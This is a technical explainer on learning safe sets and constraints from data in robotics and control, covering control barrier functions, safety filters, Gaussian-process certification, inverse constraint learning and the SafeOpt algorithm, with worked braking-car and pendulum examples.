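# Learning safe sets and constraints from data

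## What a learned safe set is

In control engineering and robotics, a safe set is a region of states from which well-chosen actions can always keep a system from breaking a constraint. The state is the list of quantities that, together with future actions, determines what the system will do. For a car on a straight road, the state is its position and speed. Engineers use safe sets to decide which actions a robot or vehicle may take and when an automatic layer should overrule its controller. They can derive the set on paper for very simple machines, but not for most machines of practical interest. A learned safe set is instead estimated from data, which can be measurements, recorded trajectories, or demonstrations by a skilled operator. How much to trust it depends on what the estimation method assumes about states the data don't cover.

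### The constraint set and the safe set

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s² at most. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres, which here is 20²/(2·5) = 40 m. If the obstacle is 30 m away, the car passes a check for "no collision now", but it can no longer stop in time. Even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

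The *constraint set* contains every state that currently satisfies the requirement, which here means every state with some gap left. The *safe set*, which control theorists also call a control invariant set, is a part of the constraint set that the system can always stay inside by taking some permitted action. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, warn against confusing the two, giving the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Roboticists call the lost states inevitable collision states. *Inevitable collision states* defines them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows, whether the obstacles are fixed or moving. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, shows that for a point mass with limited thrust, the lost region grows with the square of the speed. Doubling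 the car's speed from 20 m/s to 40 m/s, for example, raises its stopping distance from 40 m to 160 m.

A system can be at rest within its constraints and still be outside the safe set. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of an upright pendulum, a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod, that must stay within 0.3 radians of vertical while its motor delivers at most 3 N·m. At 0.3 radians, gravity exerts a torque of almost 6 N·m. The motor can hold the pendulum only up to about 0.15 radians, so about half of the permitted angles are unsafe even at rest.

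*Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this gap between "no violation yet" and "violation still avoidable" as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, and applies it to conversation. In its hypothetical example, a chat assistant should amend its reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl before any harm is apparent.

### Why people seldom write the set by hand

A safe set is harder to state than a constraint because the designer must foresee everything the system could do before reaching the bad outcome, given its actual actuators, as well as name that outcome. For the braking car, this takes one line of school physics. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) consider a car on a race track with five state variables (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate). The constraint is still simple to state: the car must stay on the track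 and keep its speed and turn rate within bounds. To find the safe set, however, they solved an equation numerically on a grid of about 159 million points. At higher speeds, the boundary of the safe set lies farther from the track edges because the car needs more room to stop or turn away. The computation required for such grids grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and they put the practical limit at about six.

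They also tried a standard hand construction, which starts from the distance to the track edge and adds a condition on how fast that distance may shrink. The resulting set contained many states that the grid computation had put outside the safe set, because the construction ignores how hard the car can accelerate or turn. Including states from which the car leaves the track is worse than making the set too small, which only wastes performance.

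The shape of the lost region can also surprise a designer. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of branching corridors. If the plane cannot avoid a crash once inside, the whole cave belongs to the lost region, as does every state outside it from which the plane can no longer avoid flying in.

It is always possible to choose a small safe set. Hsu and colleagues point out that in a static environment, the set of all collision-free resting positions is a valid safe set, because the robot can stay in it by never moving. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that ended up taking the off-ramp because they could not find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. The difficulty is finding a safe set large enough for the robot to do its task, and nobody knows in advance how large the largest one is.

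### What the data have to supply

Data can help in quite different ways, because different things may be missing.

Sometimes the constraint is unknown. An engineer tuning an automatic braking controller may not know which settings are acceptable, but can run a trial at setting x and measure a safety margin f(x), such as the metres left when the car stops. The setting passes if f(x) is at least a threshold τ. Methods such as SafeOpt, which expands a region of acceptable settings one trial at a time, learn f. If earlier trials don't affect later ones, these methods need no model of the dynamics, because the measured margin already reflects the physics of the whole run. Other methods infer a constraint from what demonstrators avoid.

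Sometimes the dynamics are unknown. A wheeled robot on the verge of sliding decelerates at µg, the coefficient of friction times gravity (Rimon and Manor, 2017, *Preliminary Solutions for Autonomous Mobile Robot Docking*), so a deceleration of 5 m/s² corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.5. On a surface with half the grip, the stopping distance doubles from 40 m to 80 m, and the safe set changes even though the constraint stays the same. Methods for unknown dynamics fit a model of the motion to data, usually with an error band around it, and use the model to find safe actions. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) describes several that do this while a controller is still learning by trial and error.

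Sometimes, as with the race car, people know both the constraint and the dynamics, and lack only the invariant region. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, assume a known model and known geometric limits, and learn the region from states and actions recorded while an expert operated the system safely. (They call the constraint set the "geometric safe set", but terms vary considerably between papers.) The accuracy of a region learned this way is limited by the accuracy of the model. If the real road is more slippery than the modelled one, adding demonstrations while keeping the same model will not correct the error.

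In each of these cases, the method delivers a *certified set*, which contains the states or settings that its current data and assumptions are enough to prove safe, rather than the safe set itself. Suppose brake tests show only that the car's deceleration is between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s². A cautious calculation uses 4.5 and requires a gap of 44.4 m at 20 m/s. A car with a gap of 42 m then falls outside the certified set, even if the true figure is 5 and the car could stop. More tests would narrow the range and enlarge the set. Learning by experiment also has to start from a *seed set* of states or settings already known to be safe, such as a parked car.

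The certified set lies inside the safe set, and the safe set lies inside the constraint set, as long as the assumptions hold. If they fail, for example because the engineers tested the car on dry asphalt and the driver meets ice, the certified set can contain states from which the car can no longer avoid violating a constraint, and the engineers can't detect this from the test data.

### Control barrier functions and safety filters

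A convenient way to store a safe set is as the sign of a function. A *control barrier function* h assigns a number to every state, non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, and has to satisfy one inequality. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard form, which in the notation used here reads

sup over u of ∇h(x)·(f₀(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

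Here x is the state and u is an action that the actuators permit. The state's velocity is f₀(x) + g(x)u, where f₀(x) is the velocity when the controller does nothing and g(x) determines how strongly, and in which direction, an action pushes the state. The gradient ∇h(x) points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and its product with the velocity is the rate at which h changes. "Sup over u" means the highest rate that any permitted action can achieve. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0, for instance a constant times h.

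The inequality means that at every state, some permitted action keeps h from falling faster than α(h). So h may fall quickly deep inside the set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. The requirement at the edge goes back to a theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942. Some later versions required that h never fall anywhere, which is safe but needlessly strict, since a car could then never use up any of its spare distance. The version with α avoids this. Ames and colleagues report that it is no stricter than necessary for a bounded set with a suitably smooth boundary, because if any controller can keep the system in the set, the function that defines the set satisfies the inequality there.

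For the braking car, h = gap − v²/10 is a valid barrier function. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, the acceleration, so h changes at the rate −v − (v/5)u. Full braking, u = −5, makes this rate zero, which is never below −α(h) inside the safe set. The state with a speed of 20 m/s and a 30 m gap has h = −10, so it is outside the set.

A *safety filter* is a layer between the controller and the machine that changes a proposed action as little as possible while keeping the system in the safe set. With a barrier function, the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the inequality. Because u enters the inequality linearly, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in every control cycle. For the car, if α(h) is simply h per second, the inequality becomes u ≤ −5 + 5h/v. At 20 m/s with 100 m to go, this limits acceleration to 10 m/s²,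 more than an ordinary car can manage, so the filter does not change the driver's input. With 60 m to go the limit is zero, so the driver may coast but not accelerate. With 50 m to go the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and with 40 m it must brake at the full 5 m/s².

A cruder filter could switch to full braking only at the edge of the safe set. This would also be safe, but in the pendulum simulation by Wabersich and colleagues, such switching makes the motor chatter back and forth.

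All of this requires a known h. Wang and colleagues say that no universal formula for h exists, and Wabersich and colleagues list constructing it with limited actuators as an open research question. Researchers are therefore interested in fitting h to recorded trajectories.

### Reasoning between the data points

A data set contains only finitely many of the infinitely many states in a region. Every method therefore needs some rule for what may happen between the data points.

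The crudest rule is a *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. Suppose a trial at one setting of the brake controller left a margin of 2 m, and the engineer is sure that the margin changes by no more than 4 m per unit on the dial. Then no setting within half a unit of the tested one can bring the margin below zero.

An *ε-net* extends this argument to a whole region. It is a set of sample points such that every point of the region lies within distance ε of at least one of them. If the margin exceeds its threshold by at least L·ε at every sample point, it meets the threshold throughout the region. Robey and colleagues draw a ball of radius ε around each recorded expert state and require h to satisfy the barrier inequality on the union of the balls, so the recorded states are automatically an ε-net of that region. Covering a region chosen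 in advance is harder, because the number of points needed grows quickly with dimension. With ε = 0.05, and distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, 10 points cover a line of length one, 100 cover a unit square, and a million cover a six-dimensional unit cube.

A *Gaussian process* replaces the hard limit with a graded one. This statistical model of an unknown function gives a mean prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at every point x. Plotted above the dial, these form a band that is narrow where the engineer has run trials and wide elsewhere. How quickly the band widens depends on the *kernel*, the function that sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated under the model. A common kernel is bell-shaped, falling from 1 at zero distance to 0.88 at half a unit and 0.14 at two units.

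For example, a model might predict a margin μ of zero before any trial, with a standard deviation σ of 1 m. After a single exact measurement of 2 m, it predicts about 1.8 m half a unit away, with σ near 0.5 m. Two units away, it predicts 0.3 m, with σ almost 1 m, because the trial provides very little information about settings that far off. To certify a setting, the engineer multiplies σ by a *confidence multiplier* β and requires μ − βσ to be at or above the threshold. With a threshold of zero and β = 2, this one trial is enough to certify settings within about 0.83 units of the measured one. With β = 3, that distance falls to about 0.61 units.

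The resulting guarantee usually holds with a stated probability. Hsu and colleagues consider such guarantees appropriate where stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner, but are more doubtful about them for self-driving cars, where rare events are the ones that matter.

Choosing β takes one more assumption. The true margin could drop sharply and recover between two trials, and no finite number of trials would rule that out. Most guarantees for Gaussian processes exclude it by assuming a bound B on the function's *RKHS norm* (for reproducing kernel Hilbert space), which measures how complex the function is relative to the chosen kernel. The function can be built by adding copies of the kernel's bell curve, each scaled in height or flipped upside down. A gentle curve needs only a few small bells and has a small norm, while a sharp swing has a large norm because it needs tall bells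 of opposite sign that nearly cancel. With the kernel above, the simplest function that passes through +1 at one setting and −1 at another has a norm of 1.5 if the settings are two units apart, 4.1 if they are half a unit apart, and 20 if they are a tenth of a unit apart. Setting B = 5 therefore assumes that the function never swings from +1 to −1 within a tenth of a unit. Trials can refute this assumption if they reveal such a swing, but they cannot confirm it.

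## Choosing the data: measurements, labels or demonstrations

Data alone cannot show that an untested setting or an unvisited state is safe. Suppose an engineer has measured the margin f at a finite number of brake settings and wants to know whether a new setting x is safe. Any function that fits the measurements and lies above the threshold τ at x can be changed to fall below τ there, with the change confined to a small region around x that contains no measured settings. The altered function fits the measurements equally well but makes x unsafe, and both functions can be smooth. Further trials at other settings only shrink the region where the function can be changed, so ruling out such a change requires an assumption about f, such as a limit on its slope.

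### Measured margins and bare labels

The Lipschitz constant L is such a limit. With it, a trial at x certifies every setting within a distance of

(f(x) − τ)/L.

For f to fall below τ inside that radius, it would have to change faster than L allows. If the instrument can be wrong by up to e, the numerator shrinks to f(x) − e − τ. In the brake example, a trial with 2 m to spare certified half a unit on either side. A trial with 10 cm to spare certifies only 0.025 units, and if the tape measure can be off by 10 cm, that trial certifies nothing beyond the tested setting.

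A "safe" label alone certifies no neighbouring points. It records only that f(x) ≥ τ, so the margin could be exactly τ at x and fall at slope L in every direction. The guaranteed radius is therefore zero for any L > 0, and a thousand such labels certify only the thousand labelled points. Both brake trials above would receive the same "pass" label, although the margin measured in one guarantees twenty times the radius of the other.

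Labels become more useful when the labeller applies a stricter standard than τ. If "pass" means at least 1 m to spare, every pass certifies a quarter of a unit. Methods that draw a ball around each state an expert visited, as Robey and colleagues do, rely on a similar margin. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the expert keeps some minimum distance from the unsafe boundary. The recordings don't contain that distance, so somebody has to choose it.

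### What each kind of data can identify

An engineer who can choose the settings and measure the margins is in the strongest position. She can place the next trial near the edge of the certified set, where a good result enlarges it, and the differences between measurements give a lower bound on how steep f is. However, she has to run the trials. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) list the drawbacks of methods that explore with Gaussian processes, including that the system can still enter unsafe states and that the methods assume a Lipschitz safety function.

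Exploration needs a seed set because there is no data before the first trial, so the argument with the pit applies to every setting, including the first one the engineer wants to try. Evidence that this setting is safe has to come from outside the method's own data, such as from physics (a parked car stays parked), years of use, or earlier runs that went well. A method that only uses existing records, or that practises in a simulator where crashes do no harm, can start without a seed set, but most methods that learn on the real machine need one.

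Safe and unsafe labels are often easy to get because a sensor can produce them. Guerrier and colleagues describe a method that takes safe and unsafe points from a laser scan of the surroundings and fits a boundary between them with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Many boundaries would fit the same labels, so the choice of classifier determines where the boundary runs in the gap between the two groups. Labels from a laser scan also describe the constraint set rather than the safe set, because the scan shows whether a spot is occupied but not whether a car arriving at 20 m/s could still avoid it. Labeling the safe set requires knowing where recovery stops being possible, which is usually what one is trying to learn from the data.

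Logs that contain failures are less of a remedy than they seem, because a failure is much weaker evidence than a success. A run that ends with the car parked and no violation proves that every state along the way was in the safe set, at least under the conditions of that day, because the log contains a sequence of actions that worked. A crash proves only that the actions taken didn't work. The car that brakes from 20 m/s only 30 m before the obstacle was still in the safe set at 60 m and had left it by 35 m, but the log of its crash doesn't show when it left.

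Even for fixed obstacles, a failed run is weak evidence if nobody noted where it failed. Chou and colleagues analyse this by dividing space into cells and counting the possible maps, each of which marks every cell as safe or unsafe. A safe run through ten undecided cells leaves one map in 1,024. A run through the same ten cells that was unsafe somewhere eliminates one map in 1,024, the one that marks all ten as safe. (Fixed logs have a further problem with states they never reached, which some methods handle by training conservatively.)

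Demonstrations of safe behaviour contain no failures. They are good evidence that the states the expert visited are safe, but they provide no direct evidence about other states. They also require a person who can operate the machine. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a growing body of work that learns from human interventions where demonstrations aren't possible.

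A learner with only safe demonstrations can treat everything outside them as unsafe, and methods that fit a barrier function to expert trajectories often do roughly this. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses an especially strict version by Lindner and colleagues, which restricts the learner to mixtures of the demonstrated runs. This version doesn't require knowing the expert's goal, but a learner that can only replay old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. The alternative is to identify states the expert had a reason to enter but avoided.

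### Inverse constraint learning

Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from demonstrations together with a known reward, a numerical score for how well a run achieves the task. Kim and colleagues motivate it with a household robot. Its owner asks for toast or clean dishes, and would not think of adding that the robot shouldn't break the plates. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and their method looks for a constraint that explains why the expert's policy earns less than the best possible one:

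1. Start from an initial guess at the constraint, which can be no constraint at all, and compute the policy with the highest reward under it.
2. Compare this policy π with the expert's policy π_E. From a class of candidate constraints, choose the c that makes J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) as large as possible, where J(π, c) is the total penalty that c is expected to impose on a run of π. This penalises what the learner does and the expert doesn't.
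3. Recompute the best policy under the new constraint and repeat. In later rounds, c has to separate the expert from all the policies found so far.

Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the best policy under at least one of the constraints found earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint at most slightly more than the expert does. The proof assumes that the true constraint is in the candidate class. The guarantee covers behaviour on the demonstrated task, so the learned constraint may still differ from the true one. They regard exact recovery as a "red herring" on realistic problems because it requires such strong assumptions.

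But if other controllers will use the safe set, it matters whether the constraint is correct. Suppose a robot can reach a doorway through a 10 m corridor or a 14 m corridor, and the expert always takes the long one. If the reward is minus the distance travelled, the first policy takes the short corridor. The expert never does, so step 2 puts a penalty there. The next policy takes the long corridor, which matches the expert, so the procedure stops with the short corridor marked as forbidden.

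This conclusion is correct if the expert minimises distance. Chou and colleagues build their method on the same principle: when a demonstration is optimal, any run that does better on the expert's objective while respecting all the known constraints must break an unknown one. But if the expert takes the long corridor out of habit, the same procedure produces a false constraint, and nothing in the recorded routes distinguishes the two cases.

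The inference can allow for some inefficiency in the expert. If the expert's cost is at most 1 + δ times the optimum, Chou and colleagues treat as certainly unsafe only runs that cost less than the demonstration divided by 1 + δ. For the corridors, 14/(1 + δ) exceeds 10 only if δ is below 0.4, so the short corridor can be inferred to be unsafe only if the expert's cost is known to be less than 40% above the optimum. When they recorded people steering a simulated car, they treated runs costing less than 90% of the demonstration as certainly unsafe, and let the probability of being unsafe fall from one to zero between 90% and 100%. The 90% threshold is a judgement about human drivers and cannot be learned from the demonstrations.

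*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) replaces the hard limit with a probability. It models the expert as noisily optimal, so a route with reward R has probability proportional to e^R. If a constraint removes routes that together had probability p, each remaining route becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated route. With a reward of −1 per metre, the unconstrained model gives the short corridor a probability of 98.2%, and forbidding it makes the expert's route 56 times as likely. A reward of −0.1 per metre implies a much noisier expert, and the factor is only 2.5.

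Five trips through the long corridor would raise this weaker factor to about 96, because the calculation treats the trips as independent. If a person takes the same corridor every morning out of habit, the calculation counts each trip as new evidence for a constraint that doesn't exist. So collecting more demonstrations from the same person can make the error worse.

A record of how people behaved before the constraint existed helps separate the constraint from their habits. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used later walks to detect an obstacle that had since appeared. Habits in the earlier recordings can become part of the reward, which leaves the constraint to account only for what changed. Their method can also miss a real constraint, because it can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. A single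 careless trip through a forbidden corridor would remove that corridor from the candidates.

### What a perfect expert leaves open

Learning the reward from the same demonstrations as the constraint would leave both ambiguous, because many combinations of the two produce the same trajectories, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes. Its method therefore takes the reward as known, and its authors expect that a suboptimal expert would lead the method to learn alternative constraints under which the demonstrations look optimal. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers usually assume that the reward is observable and look for the smallest constraint set that best explains the data. Some such preference is necessary, because forbidding one more thing that the expert never did cannot make the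 demonstrations less likely. But choosing the smallest set means that the learner allows anything the data give it no reason to forbid.

Chou and colleagues counted how many maps of the unsafe cells remain possible after demonstrations on a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps at the start. Four shortest-path demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the learner only marks the visited cells as safe. If the learner also infers that every shorter route must be unsafe, three maps remain. No further task would distinguish between these three, because no shorter route passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

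They also prove a limit on such inference. If the system moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, a learner can prove states unsafe only within Δx of the obstacle's surface. A run has to cross this outer shell before it gets any deeper, so a learner who knows that the run is unsafe still can't determine whether any deeper state is. In continuous time, the learner can prove only states on the surface unsafe.

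The cells proven unsafe are therefore part of the true unsafe set, and often a small part. A safety filter that avoids only these cells is not cautious enough, because the robot may still drive into an obstacle through a cell that nobody could prove unsafe. Getting a certified safe set from the same data requires going back to the cells the expert visited.

Flexible constraint classes often lead to the opposite error, forbidding harmless states. Kim and colleagues point out that a learner which tries a little of everything will visit every reachable state, so the constraint that best separates it from the expert forbids every state the expert didn't visit. They therefore use demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. An expert who fetches cups, wipes tables and loads the dishwasher visits more of the kitchen than one who only fetches cups, so the learned constraint forbids fewer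 harmless states.

Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition for demonstrations to determine a constraint uniquely. It requires as many independent expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must bind for each policy. Meeting this condition on a grid of 25 cells with eight moves would take 200 policies. If the constraints are known to be linear, *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) shows that far less data can suffice. With n state variables and known limits on the right-hand side, n linearly independent states at which a constraint binds determine it exactly. This also requires knowing how many constraints there are and at which states each binds, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

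*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with a perfect solver and an expert who covers everything that is safe, the learner recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those where it has already happened. These are the states outside the largest safe set. An expert who never fails never enters them, so the demonstrations look the same whether the expert was avoiding all of these states or only the obstacle. In the proof, the best classifier between learner and expert is the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's at each state, which becomes infinite exactly where the expert never goes.

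They tested this on agile and sluggish versions of a simulated car-like robot steering around a circular obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations for each. The learned constraints resembled the lost regions that they had computed separately on a grid of eight million points, including the sluggish robot's larger region. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations covered poorly. For a robot that can turn or stop almost at once, the lost region nearly coincides with the obstacle. They think this is why earlier studies with agile robots seemed to recover the obstacle itself.

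This mostly helps when the goal is a safe set, because the demonstrations already account for braking distance, but that distance is specific to the expert's machine. At 20 m/s, a constraint learned from the car that brakes at 5 m/s² permits a gap of 60 m, while a lorry that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m. A planner that looks ahead using the lorry's own braking limit would detect the problem, but a check of the current state alone would not. Conversely, a constraint learned from the lorry would needlessly bar the car from gaps between 40 and 80 m at that speed.

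### Barrier functions from inferred constraints

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use an inferred constraint to produce the labels needed to train a barrier function h. The user supplies expert demonstrations, the system's dynamics and a reference controller, which takes the place of the reward and performs the task but ignores safety. In each round, they run the reference controller with a safety filter based on the current h and train a neural network to distinguish the states on these runs from the expert's. This network then labels the states on new, unfiltered runs of the reference controller as safe or unsafe, and a second network learns h from the labels. As a shortcut, in most of their experiments they train h only in the last round. In earlier rounds, they instead search a grid of possible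 actions for the one closest to the reference controller's that stays out of forbidden states.

They compared the result with an identical barrier network trained on true labels, and with ROCBF, which succeeds the method of Robey and colleagues and treats the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe. Each entry below gives the percentage of simulated runs that collided or otherwise entered the failure set, followed by the percentage that reached the goal.

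| System | Inferred labels | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 | 0.0 / 9.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0.0 |

On the first three systems, inferring the labels worsens results only slightly. On the quadrotor, a drone model with six state variables that must not hit the ground, the collision rate rises from 1.5% with true labels to 17.1% with inferred ones. The shortcut probably accounts for part of this increase, since the rate was 9.3% without it, though training took about a quarter longer. Even 9.3% is several times the rate with true labels, and far too high for a layer meant to prevent collisions.

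The experiments also don't test the method's hardest problem, which is that an expert's habits can be mistaken for constraints. Yang and Sibai generated the demonstrations themselves, using barrier functions and the same reference controllers that the learner received, so the simulated expert had no reason other than safety to depart from the reference. They acknowledge that an expert who deviates for other reasons would make the learned set too small. Choosing the cut-off at which a state counts as forbidden is also difficult. They report that performance is highly sensitive to it, used values from 0.3 to 0.6 depending on the system, and suggest choosing it on validation data. But a user who turned to demonstrations because the failure states were hard to specify may have no collision count to tune it against.

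Vishwakarma and colleagues ask for less from the expert: positions only, with no record of the actions. They start from adversarial imitation learning, in which one network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's movements from the learner's while the learner tries to become indistinguishable. Their change is to make the discriminator score a move from state s to state s′ by

h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)),

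which is the barrier inequality for a system that moves in discrete steps. A positive score means that h fell no faster than permitted. Additional terms push h above zero on expert states and below zero on learner states.

This treats all of the learner's data as unsafe, although some of it must be safe, especially late in training, when the learner resembles the expert. Vishwakarma and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. They also warn that the method can suppress safe behaviour when the expert demonstrates only a narrow range of valid strategies, which is the corridor problem again.

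In a simulated maze with a wall that was absent during training, none of the three imitation algorithms tested had any collisions when using the barrier score. Without it, one collided in 20.5% of runs and another in 12.3%, but the third (AIRL, or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) still had no collisions. Four variants were also tested on a real one-tenth-scale car, with 20 trials each. The two without the barrier score collided 10 and 6 times and never reached the goal. The two with it never collided, and one reached the goal once and the other 13 times. Twenty trials without a collision are encouraging, but the true crash rate could still be high. A car that crashed in one trial out of seven on average would still get through 20 without a crash about 5% of the time.

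The expert's contribution to this safety is also doubtful. The demonstrations for the real car were recorded in a room without obstacles. The discriminator received the robot's position and a value showing whether the map cell beneath it was occupied, and the learner practised in simulation among randomly placed obstacles. Since the expert's cells were always free and the learner's sometimes weren't, the discriminator could learn to penalise occupied cells without any demonstration of avoiding one. In the real trials, a motion-capture system supplied the obstacle positions. Because h depends only on position and occupancy, it cannot represent a stopping distance that grows with speed.

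## Growing a safe set by experiment

An engineer who can run her own trials doesn't have to work out why an expert avoided something. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that chooses the trials for her. It searches for the best setting of a machine while trying only settings it has already certified as safe.

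SafeOpt explores a machine's settings rather than its states. The machine returns to the same starting condition before every trial, so one trial can't endanger the next, and the engineer can change settings without running the machine at those in between. A setting is therefore safe exactly when its margin f(x) is at least τ, so the constraint set and the safe set are the same. Exploring the states of a running machine is harder, because a bad move may be impossible to undo. In the original version of SafeOpt, f is also the score to maximise, as when the engineer wants the brake setting that leaves the most room.

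### One round of SafeOpt

The engineer supplies a finite list of candidate settings, a kernel, a confidence multiplier β, a Lipschitz constant L, a threshold τ and a seed set. Each round has five steps:

1. Using the trials so far, a Gaussian process gives μ(x) and σ(x) at every candidate. The lower bound ℓ(x) is μ(x) − βσ(x), and the upper bound u(x) is μ(x) + βσ(x). Where an earlier round gave a tighter bound, the algorithm keeps it.
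2. A candidate x′ joins the certified set if some certified setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ τ, where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two.
3. The algorithm lists the *potential maximisers*, the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified set. No other certified setting can be the best one.
4. It lists the *potential expanders*, the certified settings x for which u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ τ for at least one uncertified x′. A trial at such a setting would certify something new if it went as well as the bounds allow.
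5. From the two lists together, it picks the setting with the largest gap between u and ℓ, and the engineer runs a trial there.

The rule for adding settings is the Lipschitz argument for a single trial, with ℓ(x) in place of the measured margin. A seed is initially known only to be safe, so its ℓ starts at τ, and it certifies no other setting until a trial shows that it has some margin.

Suppose three certified settings, A, B and C, have margins of 1.0 to 1.4 m, 0.5 to 0.9 m, and 0.3 to 1.2 m. B cannot be the best, because its margin is at most 0.9 m and A's is at least 1.0 m. B may still be worth testing if it lies near the edge of the certified set, because with L = 2 m per unit, a margin of 0.9 m would certify every setting within 0.45 units. But SafeOpt would test C first, because its margin is the most uncertain.

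A simpler algorithm could skip the expanders and always try the certified setting with the highest upper bound. Sui and colleagues compared it with SafeOpt on 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid, with 100 seeds for each function and 100 trials per run. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best value it could safely reach. The simpler algorithm sometimes got stuck because it never tested low-scoring settings at the edge, even when better ones lay beyond them.

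They also ran SafeOpt on recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries, where each setting was a configuration of stimulating electrodes and a bad one could be painful. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to find the best setting without regard to safety, soon chose configurations below the safety threshold. SafeOpt rarely chose such configurations, and it still explored a large part of the reachable ones. But they had fitted the kernel to 351 recorded stimulations, and an engineer starting on a new machine would not have comparable data.

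### An example in one dimension

Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 4 and the true margin is f(x) = |x − 1.5| − 0.5, with τ = 0. The margin is 1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1, is negative between 1 and 2, and rises to 2 at x = 4. Learning starts at x = 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the lower bound at every certified setting is exactly 0.1 below the true margin.

If the certified set ends at x < 0.9, the lower bound there is 0.9 − x, so the next step moves the edge outward by (0.9 − x)/L.

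| Assumed L | Edge after one step | After two | After three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.7875 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The steepest slope of f is 1, so L = 1 is exactly right, and the edge reaches 0.9 in one step. It never reaches 1, because settings between 0.9 and 1 have margins smaller than the 0.1 of uncertainty. With L = 2, each step covers half of the remaining distance to 0.9, so overestimating L slows the expansion here but doesn't change the limit.

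On a grid, it can also make the final safe set smaller. If the candidates are 0.01 apart and L = 2, the set's edge stops at 0.89, where the permitted step is only half the grid spacing. If they are 0.5 apart, the algorithm never leaves x = 0, because its first step can reach only 0.45.

The settings beyond x = 2 are safe, and x = 4 has twice the margin of any setting the algorithm can reach. But with a valid L, the algorithm can't reach them from below x = 1. It certifies every setting within some distance of an already certified one, so to get from below 1 to above 2 it would have to certify the unsafe settings in between, which a valid L prevents. If the engineer has independent evidence that x = 3 is safe, she can add it to the seed set, and the algorithm will then expand the certified set from there as well.

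With L = 0.5, the first step certifies everything up to 1.8, including the unsafe stretch from 1 to 1.8. The uncertainty is largest far from x = 0, so the algorithm may soon pick a setting in that stretch. If a trial at x = 1.5 gives a margin of −0.5, that setting still stays in the certified set, because the lower bound of 0.9 at x = 0, less 0.5 × 1.5, is 0.15, and the rule for adding settings never removes any. The measurements at x = 0 and x = 1.5 prove that L is too small, since a fall of 1.5 over a distance of 1.5 requires a slope of at least 1, but the engineer learns this only after running an unsafe trial. A trial at x = 0.5 would have revealed the same slope safely, but the algorithm doesn't require testing there first.

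### The two parts of the guarantee

Sui and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. First, every trial has a margin of at least τ. Second, after enough trials, the setting with the highest lower bound is within a chosen accuracy e of the best safely reachable setting.

The safely reachable set is built by starting with the seed set, adding every setting that the current set would certify if its margins were known to within e, and repeating until nothing changes. No algorithm that relies on L and measures f only to within e can certify more than this. In the example, with e = 0.1 and a valid L, the reachable settings run from 0 to 0.9 and the best of them is x = 0, so the guarantee is satisfied even though x = 4 is twice as good.

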